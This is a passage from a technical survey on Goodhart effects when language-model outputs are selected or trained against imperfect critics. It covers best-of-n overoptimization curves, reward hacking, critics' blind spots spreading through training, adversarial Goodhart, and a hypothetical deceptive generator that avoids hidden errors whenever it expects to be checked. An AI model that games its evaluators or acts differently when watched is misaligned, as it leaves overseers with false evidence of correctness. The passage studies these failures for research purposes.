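When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal grows without limit as the score threshold rises. If the error varies more, the average goal can fall instead. For example, with a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point on a high threshold lowers the average goal by about a quarter of a point. But score and goal are then negatively correlated across all outputs, so an ordinary test would reveal the problem. Under joint normality, the relationship between score and goal is the same at very high scores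 as at middling ones, so extremal Goodhart can't occur.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between goal and error doesn't change the form of Goodhart's law when both have light tails. Their proof covers only the jointly normal case, and the example of a critic that misjudges middling outputs is a counterexample to the broader claim.

In their second case, which is strong, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the errors have a heavy tail overall but are largest where the goal is close to zero. For a high threshold m, the average goal among selected outputs falls roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10, this is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. A lighter tail lowers the average more here because an error of a given size then occurs only on even worse outputs.

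The worst result comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who construct a critic whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails on worse outputs. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected outputs falls without limit. Measuring the critic's average error and variance at each level of quality would not reveal this problem.

### Bounded scores and yes-or-no critics

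Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because heavy tails require scores that can become arbitrarily large. Researchers who train systems on Atari games, for example, often limit each change in the game score to between -1 and 1. If extreme values are real, however, a cap hides differences between them. A trading system with capped rewards could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A very high cap also does little to prevent the problem. A language model can read only finitely many texts, so its scores are always bounded, but they can still behave like heavy-tailed scores over the range that selection reaches.

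Capping also limits the damage in the two-normal example, and how much depends on the cap. All outputs that reach the cap tie for first, so with unlimited candidates best-of-n picks one of them at random.

| Cap | Winner correct, unlimited candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.66 |

The figures are for the wider spread and a base rate of 0.5. Capping scores at 3 makes unlimited selection no better than picking at random, because the outputs tied at 3 then include those that would have scored much higher. Without the cap, a score of exactly 3 is evidence of correctness.

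A yes-or-no critic is the extreme case of a bounded score because it has only two bins. Iyengar's limit is then the credibility of a pass, which is also the ceiling for repeated attempts. Selection alone therefore can't cause the collapse seen with scores. A KL penalty doesn't change this ceiling, because the best generator under the penalty makes every passing output more likely by the same factor, so the share of passing outputs that are correct stays the same.

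The ceiling can still be low. Many yes-or-no critics apply a pass mark to a score, and a stricter mark isn't always better. In the two-normal example, raising the mark from 1 to 5 lowers the credibility of a pass from 0.66 to 0.07. Extremal Goodhart can also affect a yes-or-no critic if training moves the generator towards kinds of output that nobody used to measure f.

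## Measured curves of quality against selection pressure

Quality can keep rising as selection gets stronger, level off, or rise and then fall, depending on how the critic errs. Finding out which happens with a real critic requires gold scores for a very large number of outputs, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them all. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model to supply the gold scores and to label the data on which they trained smaller reward models as critics.

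The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the critics had between 3 million and 3 billion. The generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human-written answers to instructions. It wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one. The team made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10,000 for testing and trained critics on up to 90,000. They scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set the average for unselected answers to 0.

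They then optimized answers against each critic, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the critic's score kept rising.

### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. The curves that fitted the average gold scores were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

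The coefficient α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Both depend on the critic and on the method of optimization. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n law has stronger support, because they chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates and it then accurately predicted new results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning law can't be right for very small changes to the generator, because it makes the initial slope infinite.

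Under the best-of-n law, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With illustrative, unfitted values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Average gold score | Average gold score if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
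| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 3.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 0.38 | 3.58 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Quality peaks at about 147 candidates and falls back to its starting level at about 24 million. Ten candidates give 83% of the maximum gain, and going from 147 to 1,000 loses 5% of it. A developer using a critic like this one would therefore lose little by drawing several times too many candidates. But the critic's score keeps rising after quality peaks, so the developer could not detect the decline from the score alone.

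Under the reinforcement learning law, quality peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. KL divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods, but they look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the critic's score. Reinforcement learning at first has the lower gold score for a given critic score, but its gold score peaks higher.

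### What moves the peak

Larger critics had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly under strong selection. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted critics of every size, and only β changed. Critics trained on more comparisons also gave better gold scores and a smaller gap between proxy and gold. However, the coefficients changed less smoothly with the amount of data than with critic size.

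Critics of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model preferred. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that critics with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and training data. If that held generally, an ordinary accuracy test would help predict where the gold score peaks.

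The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers and gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment compared only these two sizes, so it is weak evidence that a critic's peak stays at the same KL divergence when a developer upgrades the generator.

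A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on quality as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the generator had the same gold score with or without the penalty but a higher critic score with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The same law gives a rough estimate of what a developer would gain by replacing the critic during training. If k freshly trained critics each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single critic. Ten critics would add 2.3βd. The team did not test this projection, and it must fail for large k because the law breaks down over very short distances.

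### Regressional and extremal Goodhart in the coefficients

If regressional Goodhart, the ordinary loss from selecting on noise, were the only problem, both scores would be roughly linear in d, and the gold score would have the smaller slope. Gao and colleagues therefore measure that loss as the slope of the critic's score minus α.

The earlier shrinkage example gives about the illustrative value α = 1. When true values and errors are normal with equal variance, the gold score of the best of n candidates is about d, shown in the last column of the table. The exact scores were 1.09 for ten candidates and 2.29 for a thousand, compared with 1.18 and 2.43 in that column.

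On the same reading, β comes mostly from extremal Goodhart, as selection pushes answers away from the kind the critic was trained on. The fall in β for larger critics would then mean that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately. This is plausible, but the curves alone can't confirm it, because dependent or heavy-tailed errors can produce a similar peak among ordinary outputs.

The experiment does not cover two kinds of failure. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, where the generator deliberately manipulates the critic, and they warn that the laws may break down for models that are. Their gold score also comes from a reward model, so errors it shares with the critics don't appear in the gap between proxy and gold scores. The measured decline may therefore understate the real one.

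### From average quality to the credibility of one output

The gold score in these laws is an average over many answers, so it doesn't determine how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Suppose an answer counts as correct when its gold score is above 2, and selection has raised the average to 1. If the selected answers' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.71, about 8% of them are correct. If instead 30% of them score 3 and the rest score 0.14, the average is also 1, but 30% are correct.

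A return to the starting average can be equally misleading, because selection may have made most answers worse and a minority much better. If a fifth of the selected answers score 3 and the others score −0.75, the average is 0, as it was before selection. But 20% of them are correct, compared with 2.3% of unselected answers if those scores are normally distributed.

Individual questions also depart from the average curve. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the gold score fell and then recovered as one of their smaller critics, with 12 million parameters, selected from more answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The critic's top choice out of ten was "A sponge", the usual answer, with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice out of 100 was a tornado, which scored −0.34 and was still the top choice out of 1,000. Its top choice out of 30,000 was a pothole, which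 scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

Average quality and credibility are equal when the gold score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in benchmarks with known answers. The average gold score is then the share of selected answers that are correct.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported a peak of this kind a year before Gao and colleagues' experiment. Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained a 6-billion-parameter critic to predict whether a solution reached the correct final answer. A generator of the same size wrote many solutions to each test problem, and they submitted the one the critic scored highest. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem, a KL divergence of about 5 nats, and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong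 solutions that the critic scores highly.

They call such solutions adversarial, although the generator in this experiment had no access to the critic and could not tailor solutions to fool it. It wrote enough solutions that some had flaws the critic missed. In a separate comparison, a large generator with a small critic performed much better than a small generator with a large critic. They think this suggests that the critic often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. If so, it would miss many such flaws.

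The decline can be much steeper. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, write up to 512 answers per question and selected the one that scored highest under OASST, an open reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, then, the top score among 512 answers was strong evidence that the answer was wrong. All three declines happened within 5.2 nats of KL divergence, so a KL limit that is safe for one critic and task can be far too loose for another.

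### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the critic, K the limit on KL divergence, and σ the standard deviation of the gold scores. They prove that in a simplified model the average gain in gold score is at most

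σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is therefore limited by whichever is smaller, the KL limit or roughly the logarithm of the amount of data.

The limit from K holds because an answer chosen without any information about quality has an average gain of zero, and moving K nats away from that choice can add at most σ√(2K) when gold scores are normal. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give the critic no information about any others. The critic can therefore do no better than find the highest of the relevant responses among those 2M, and the highest of m normal values grows like √(2 log m). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a critic that come within a constant factor of the bound.

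To test how the amount of training data matters, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated these critics on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each critic, they found the number of candidates that gave the highest average gold score and compared that peak with the amount of training data.

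When the preference labels had no noise, a straight line in the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest critic the figure was 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in the square root of M and 57.1% for a line in M. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered the fit to around 95–96%. A line in log M did almost as well throughout, and for the smallest critic the two fits were too close to tell apart. Under either form, each extra unit of quality needs many times more data. For example, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

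The experiment doesn't test the formula's other claim, that the useful KL divergence is about log M. With p = 1, the 300,000 comparisons would support 13.3 nats, but best-of-8,192 sampling reaches only 8.0. The amount of data could therefore have been the limit at that point only if p was well below 1, and the team did not estimate p.

Their theory also predicts that quality levels off rather than falls. A larger KL limit can't lower the best achievable gain, since the generator doesn't have to use the whole limit. The critic in their construction gives each response the gold score that the comparisons imply on average, which is the correction Smith and Winkler recommended for the optimizer's curse. With such a critic, the winner's expected gold score equals its critic score, so stronger selection never makes the output worse. Critics trained in the usual way have no such guarantee. Aouad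 and colleagues fitted their law only to the highest point of each curve, so it predicts how high quality can get but not whether quality then falls.

### The shapes a curve can take

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem about the whole curve. For best-of-n and some related methods, they conclude that average true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible shapes:

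- Quality rises throughout.
- Quality rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- Quality falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- Quality falls from the start.

They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but a curve that rises throughout also satisfies it. The theorem would establish that quality never recovers once it has risen and then started to fall.

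The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad, because quality can rise, fall and rise again as the number of outputs grows. Suppose an output is correct only if its score is in the top millionth, or between the top 10% and the top 0.1%. A single output is correct with probability 0.10, and the highest-scoring of 100 with probability 0.90. The highest-scoring of 10,000 is correct with probability only 0.01, because its score usually falls between the top 0.1% and the top millionth, where outputs are incorrect. The highest-scoring of ten million is almost certainly correct.

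For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. This condition is a reasonable guess for many critics, and it holds in the earlier example where wrong outputs have more widely spread scores. But checking it requires labelled outputs with the critic's highest scores, and a small labelled sample will contain few, if any.

### Stopping at the peak

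If the curve has a single peak, a developer can look for it and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both critic scores and true scores. It replaces each critic score by its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and finds the n at which

the integral from 0 to 1 of quality(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

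The left side is the rate at which average quality changes as n increases. The factor 1 + n log u is positive for about the top 1/n of outputs and negative for the rest. At n = 100, further candidates help only if the top 1% of outputs are better than the lower-ranked ones, among which those just below the top 1% count most. A labelled sample of 1,000 outputs contains about ten in the top 1%, so it gives only a rough answer at n = 100 and can't show whether n = 10,000 is too many.

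The procedure can also tune soft selection, where each candidate's chance of being chosen rises exponentially with its score. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the critic agree perfectly with the true score except among the top 5% of responses, where a higher critic score meant a worse response. With 50 candidates, the top scorer comes from this 5% about 92% of the time. From about 50 candidates onwards, tuned soft selection gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

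They also trained 44-million-parameter critics on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. With some critics, the true score rose and then fell as selection pressure increased, and stopping at the peak avoided the loss. When a critic disagreed with the true score throughout, it was best to ignore the critic and keep the generator's original distribution.

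Hedging preserves the quality gains available from selecting with the critic, but it can't raise the peak. It also requires true scores, at least once, for outputs like those the system will later select.

### Discounting unusual outputs

A system can give less weight to high scores on outputs that the generator rarely produces, instead of stopping early. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much protection this offers. It starts from the critic's mean squared error on ordinary outputs, ε². On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε² of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.1, or that 99% of scores are perfect and 1% are completely wrong. If the critic overrates the outputs in that 1%, best-of-n with a few hundred candidates will usually find one of them.

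The risk depends on the ratio of each output's probability after selection to its probability before. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, but Huang and colleagues average the ratio itself, which gives much more weight to outputs that selection makes far more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the critic overstates the selected outputs' quality by at most √(Cε²) on average, where C is the average ratio. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

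| Candidates | C | Greatest average overstatement when ε² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 500 | no useful limit |

With 1,000 candidates the formula gives 2.2, which is uninformative when scores run from 0 to 1. A critic's accuracy on ordinary outputs can therefore guarantee very little about the output it scores highest out of 1,000, although its actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that every method of selecting outputs has cases in which it falls short of a target distribution by at least a quarter of √(Cε²), where C now describes the target. For C = 50 and ε² = 0.01, that shortfall is about 0.18.

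Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, maximizes the critic's score minus a penalty on C. It raises each output's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, whereas a KL penalty raises it exponentially with the score. The penalty on C is also large for generators that exploit heavy-tailed scores while staying within a KL limit. One of the earlier examples has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a C of about 100,000.

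InferenceTimePessimism draws candidates and accepts each with the appropriate probability. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that one is accepted, but it doesn't strengthen the selection, which depends only on the size of the penalty. Quality therefore doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows. On GSM8K with the OASST critic, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell for several generators, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and levelled off.

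Yu and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, consider the method too conservative. They say it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen number of candidates, because it treats all departures from the generator's usual output alike. Their own method, called caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the critic. They train a small network to reproduce the critic's internal features on the generator's typical answers, without using correctness labels. When the network reproduces a new answer's features badly, the answer is probably unusual, and the system subtracts a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

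| Benchmark, with 512 candidates | Critic's score alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The network had trained only on GSM8K problems. On that benchmark, the combined score also raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, which stopping early can't do. Yu and colleagues say its accuracy improves steadily with more candidates, but in their figures it falls 1.5 points from the peak to 512 candidates. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the critic's score and picking the most familiar answer worked best.

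Two examples suggest why this works. Among 1,000 solutions to a problem about laundry, the critic gave the top rank to a long one that halved the wrong person's load. The combined score moved it to 996th. On another problem, the critic ranked a short, correct solution 976th, and the combined score moved it to first. Only the short solution followed the required answer format, so part of the improvement may come from preferring well-formatted answers.

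The versions of the network that reproduced the critic's features most accurately gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers and so were worse at detecting them. Replacing the critic's features with those of a random network worked much less well, reaching at most 74.9% on GSM8K with 512 candidates.

Favouring outputs that are typical of the generator is useful when typical answers are reasonably often correct, or when the answers the critic scores highest are worse than typical ones. On an open mathematical problem, nearly all of a generator's typical proofs may be wrong, and a correct proof may need a step that the generator rarely takes. A penalty on unusual outputs would then lower the score of the correct proof as well as the scores of proofs that exploit the critic.

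## Generators that learn what the critic misses

Best-of-n and repeated sampling do not change how often the generator writes outputs that the critic misjudges. Training on the critic's verdicts can make such outputs more common. Developers collect the outputs that passed and train the generator to write more like them, so the next version also learns from any wrong outputs that passed.

### Visible and hidden errors

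Suppose that 20% of a generator's outputs are correct (p = 0.2) and that correct outputs pass with probability t = 0.9. Of its wrong outputs, 90% contain visible errors, which the critic misses 2% of the time. The other 10% contain hidden errors, which it misses 80% of the time. The false pass rate is the average over both kinds:

f = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098

Now suppose a developer trains a new generator to reproduce the mix of outputs that passed. Out of 1,000 outputs from the original generator, 180 of the 200 correct ones pass, along with about 14 of the 720 with visible errors and 64 of the 80 with hidden errors. The new generator produces all three kinds in the same proportions as the passing outputs, so 82% of its errors are hidden. The critic's false pass rate is now 0.66, even though the critic hasn't changed.

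| Round | Correct before the check | Share of errors that are hidden | Pass rate | f | Likelihood ratio | Credibility after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.098 | 9.2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

By the third round, a pass is barely evidence that an output is correct. Credibility still rises because training has raised the base rate, but passing the third check puts it only two percentage points above that rate. A developer who kept using the original false pass rate of 0.098 would calculate a third-round credibility of 0.97 and expect 3% of accepted outputs to be wrong, when the true figure is 22%.

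The rise in f doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let a be the probability that a given kind of wrong output passes, so that f is the average of a over all wrong outputs. Imitating the survivors multiplies the share of each kind by its own a. The new false pass rate is therefore the average of a² divided by the average of a, which equals

new f = f + Var(a)/f

where Var(a) is the variance of the pass probability across wrong outputs. Under exact imitation f can't fall, and it rises unless every error is equally likely to pass. In the example the variance is 0.055, and dividing by 0.098 gives the first jump of 0.56. The true pass rate rises in the same way if some correct outputs pass more often than others, a complication the example leaves out.

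When a critic has many blind spots, the number of passing outputs that contain a given error depends on how common the error is as well as how often the critic misses it, so training won't necessarily exploit the most often missed error first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both before training generators against language-model judges. In all 12 of the main runs where training exploited a judge, the first blind spot exploited was the one with the highest product of the two measures. It was also the one the judge missed most often in only six of those runs. In some runs another blind spot took over later, and it was one the judge missed more often, as the imitation model predicts.

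Those experiments also suggest that exploitation has limits. The generators almost never produced the relevant errors naturally, so Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of them to the generators' earlier training. Control runs without these examples showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard prompts, where a wrong answer that passes may be the only one of several attempts to earn a reward, which gives it a large influence on training.

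### When hidden errors pass more often than correct outputs

In the worked example, correct outputs still pass slightly more often than hidden errors, so they slowly win. Let h be the pass probability of a hidden error. After k rounds of exact imitation, the odds of a correct output against one with a hidden error are

(starting share correct / starting share with hidden errors) × (t/h)^k

With t = 0.9 and h = 0.8, each round multiplies these odds by 1.125. If h is 0.95 instead, each round multiplies them by 0.947, so they shrink towards zero.

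| Rounds | Credibility if hidden errors pass 80% of the time | Credibility if they pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 43 | 0.997 | 0.20 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.01 |

The critic in the last column tests well at first, with a false pass rate of 0.113, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Accuracy improves for two rounds while training removes the visible errors. By the third round f is 0.95, which is higher than t, so a pass is then evidence of error. After 43 rounds the accepted outputs are no more accurate than the original generator's unchecked outputs.

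Making hidden errors rarer at the start delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. With the original shares, outputs with hidden errors outnumber correct ones after 17 rounds. If hidden errors began 100,000 times rarer, this would take about 230 rounds. In practice, however, a generator might never write an error that rare during training, and then training would have nothing to amplify.

Hidden errors can pass more often than correct outputs if, for example, the judge prefers confident prose to careful case distinctions.

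Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for GRPO, a common training method that rewards outputs which score better than other attempts at the same prompt. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, their equation for its rate of change is

dp/d(time) = η × (t − f)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the critic's verdicts. Accuracy rises towards 1 if t is greater than f and falls towards 0 if f is greater than t. So as long as correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones, the critic's mistakes change how fast the generator improves but not the accuracy it approaches. In an experiment, a small language model trained on Python tasks with artificially corrupted verdicts became more accurate when t was greater than f and less accurate when f was greater than t, as predicted.

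That conclusion is more optimistic than the hidden-error model because the conclusion assumes t and f stay constant. Rad and colleagues note that both can change during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction of change at that moment. In the 95% case, t − f starts at 0.79 and turns negative in the third round, so someone who measured it only at the start would predict perfect accuracy for a generator whose accuracy is heading towards zero.

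### Adversarial Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial Goodhart" for failures that another agent causes by pursuing its own goals. In one form, someone rewards others for scoring well on a measure, and they raise the score in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras.

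An agent can also exploit a measure without any reward. In the paper's simple model, a score equals quality plus an error, and the agent favours outputs for which the error multiplied by the output's value to the agent's own goal is large. For example, a generator whose goal is to make readers accept a conclusion would write arguments for it when the critic will overrate them, and arguments against it when the critic will underrate them. Its outputs as a whole are balanced, so a random sample taken before the critic checks them would show no bias, but the ones that pass favour the conclusion.

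The false pass rate can rise even if the generator isn't an agent of this kind. The imitation model has no goals or knowledge of the critic, and hidden errors spread in it only because the critic passes outputs that contain them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, in which each generation resembles the selected members of the last, as a form of selection pressure that needs no adversary.

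*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this kind of learning in loops where a language model rewrites prompts and the system keeps the highest-scoring versions. One loop kept a broken prompt because a fault in the scoring software had raised its score. Wahi concludes that such loops select for the critic's errors instead of averaging them out. The paper is a practitioner's account based on small test sets, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

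Deliberate deception requires more. The generator must in some sense represent that an output is wrong, or that it might be, and choose it because the critic will accept it. The difference matters for anyone who wants to measure f:

- Under blind selection, such as best-of-n, the generator doesn't change, so a false pass rate measured on its ordinary outputs stays valid for those outputs.
- When a generator learns from verdicts, each round of training can make the last measurement out of date.
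- With a deceptive generator even a new measurement may be too low, because the generator might avoid hidden errors whenever it expects someone to check the answers.

### The worst-case false pass rate

One way to allow for all of these possibilities is to ask how badly the critic could do against any generator. Aksu defines a worst-case false pass rate, which he calls the adversarial false-acceptance rate:

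f_max = the highest pass probability that any generator of only wrong outputs could achieve

A critic is robust in his sense if t/f_max is greater than 1. A pass then multiplies the odds that the output is correct by at least t/f_max, however the generator produced it. If f_max is at least t, a pass is not guaranteed to raise those odds.

In the first worked example, f_max is 0.80, so the guaranteed likelihood ratio is only 1.125. The measured ratio starts at 9.2, but three rounds of imitation bring it down almost to the guaranteed value.

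A critic's average accuracy doesn't limit f_max, because the average weights each error by how often the current generator makes it. If hidden errors were one in a million of the generator's wrong outputs, f would be 0.02 and f_max would still be 0.80. If a critic always gives the same verdict on the same output, a single wrong output that passes makes f_max 1, because a generator could write that output every time. Testing the critic on more ordinary outputs doesn't solve this. If it rejects all of 1,000 wrong outputs chosen at random from a generator, its f for that generator is probably below 0.3%, but its f_max could still be 1.

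The average still gives a weaker guarantee if the generator hasn't changed much. If training after f is measured multiplies each error's share of all errors by at most C, then f can rise to at most C times its measured value. In the worked example, the first round of training multiplies the share of hidden errors by 8.2, so f can rise from 0.098 to at most 0.80. It rises to 0.66.

For many critics, f_max is too pessimistic to be useful, because a generator must find the worst error before repeating it. The measure is most useful for distinguishing between kinds of critic. Aksu points out that a sound proof checker limits false acceptance no matter how the prover found the proof, whereas learned reward models often have no such limit.

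### A self-play experiment with a hidden answer check

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measures how f changes when a language model learns from its own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question, then acted as the critic and judged each answer and its working without seeing the correct solution. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, Zhou trained it to prefer the accepted one. Each of the two training rounds used 128 questions.

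A separate program checked final answers on other questions against the benchmark's answer key. Neither the generator nor the critic had access to this check, and training did not use it, so it could show whether a higher pass rate meant better answers. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

Zhou's table gives f and t − f. Adding them gives t, which we can then use to calculate the likelihood ratio and credibility.

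| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| False pass rate, f | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| True pass rate, t | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| Credibility of a pass | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The pass rate and accuracy after self-play are averages over three runs, and the figures for f and t come from the run with the smallest effect. The critic was weak even before training, when a pass raised the probability of a correct answer from 21% to 28%. After training, a pass raised it by about one percentage point.

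On a smaller set of 128 questions, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. The judge's false pass rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 because the answers changed, not because its standards loosened. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93, so the judge that was strictest at the start accepted the largest share of errors at the end. The accepted answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the trained model's errors, while a judge that had to write its own answer first rejected nearly all of them.

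Accuracy after training was lower than the imitation model predicts. It would have risen to about 0.28 if training had reproduced the mix of accepted answers. A likely reason is that whatever makes an error convincing carries over to new questions more easily than correctness does, because each new question needs its own calculation.

In a control run, Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the key instead of answers the judge accepted. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then stayed almost the same, which suggests that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, so the generator learned little mathematics even when it was rewarded for correct answers.

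### How much room the generator has to be wrong

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring the model to return a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format, with its usual reasoning switched off. When Zhou allowed reasoning, the Qwen3 models answered 76–88% of the questions correctly before training. An accuracy of 0.20 is therefore a poor measure of how well such models do arithmetic, but the setup simulates a generator working on problems at the edge of its ability.

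The size of the gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on how often the generator is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t) ≤ 1 − p

The equality comes from subtracting p from the pass rate, pt + (1 − p)f. If p is the generator's current accuracy, the limit of 1 − p always holds because a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. The experiments test how close training comes to that limit.

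| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | f after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

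The gap is much smaller at high accuracy, but a pass still isn't strong evidence. With reasoning allowed, f after training was 0.54, so the likelihood ratio was at most 1/0.54, or 1.9. If accuracy stayed at 84%, a pass raised the probability that an output was correct to no more than about 90%.

The generator doesn't always learn to exploit the critic's blind spot. Zhou repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma-3-12B with five random seeds. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, and f rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor f rose. All five runs used the same generator, critic and training procedure, so a developer can't assume that a false pass rate from one training run applies to the next. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose f started at 0.13, showed a weaker version of the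 same pattern.

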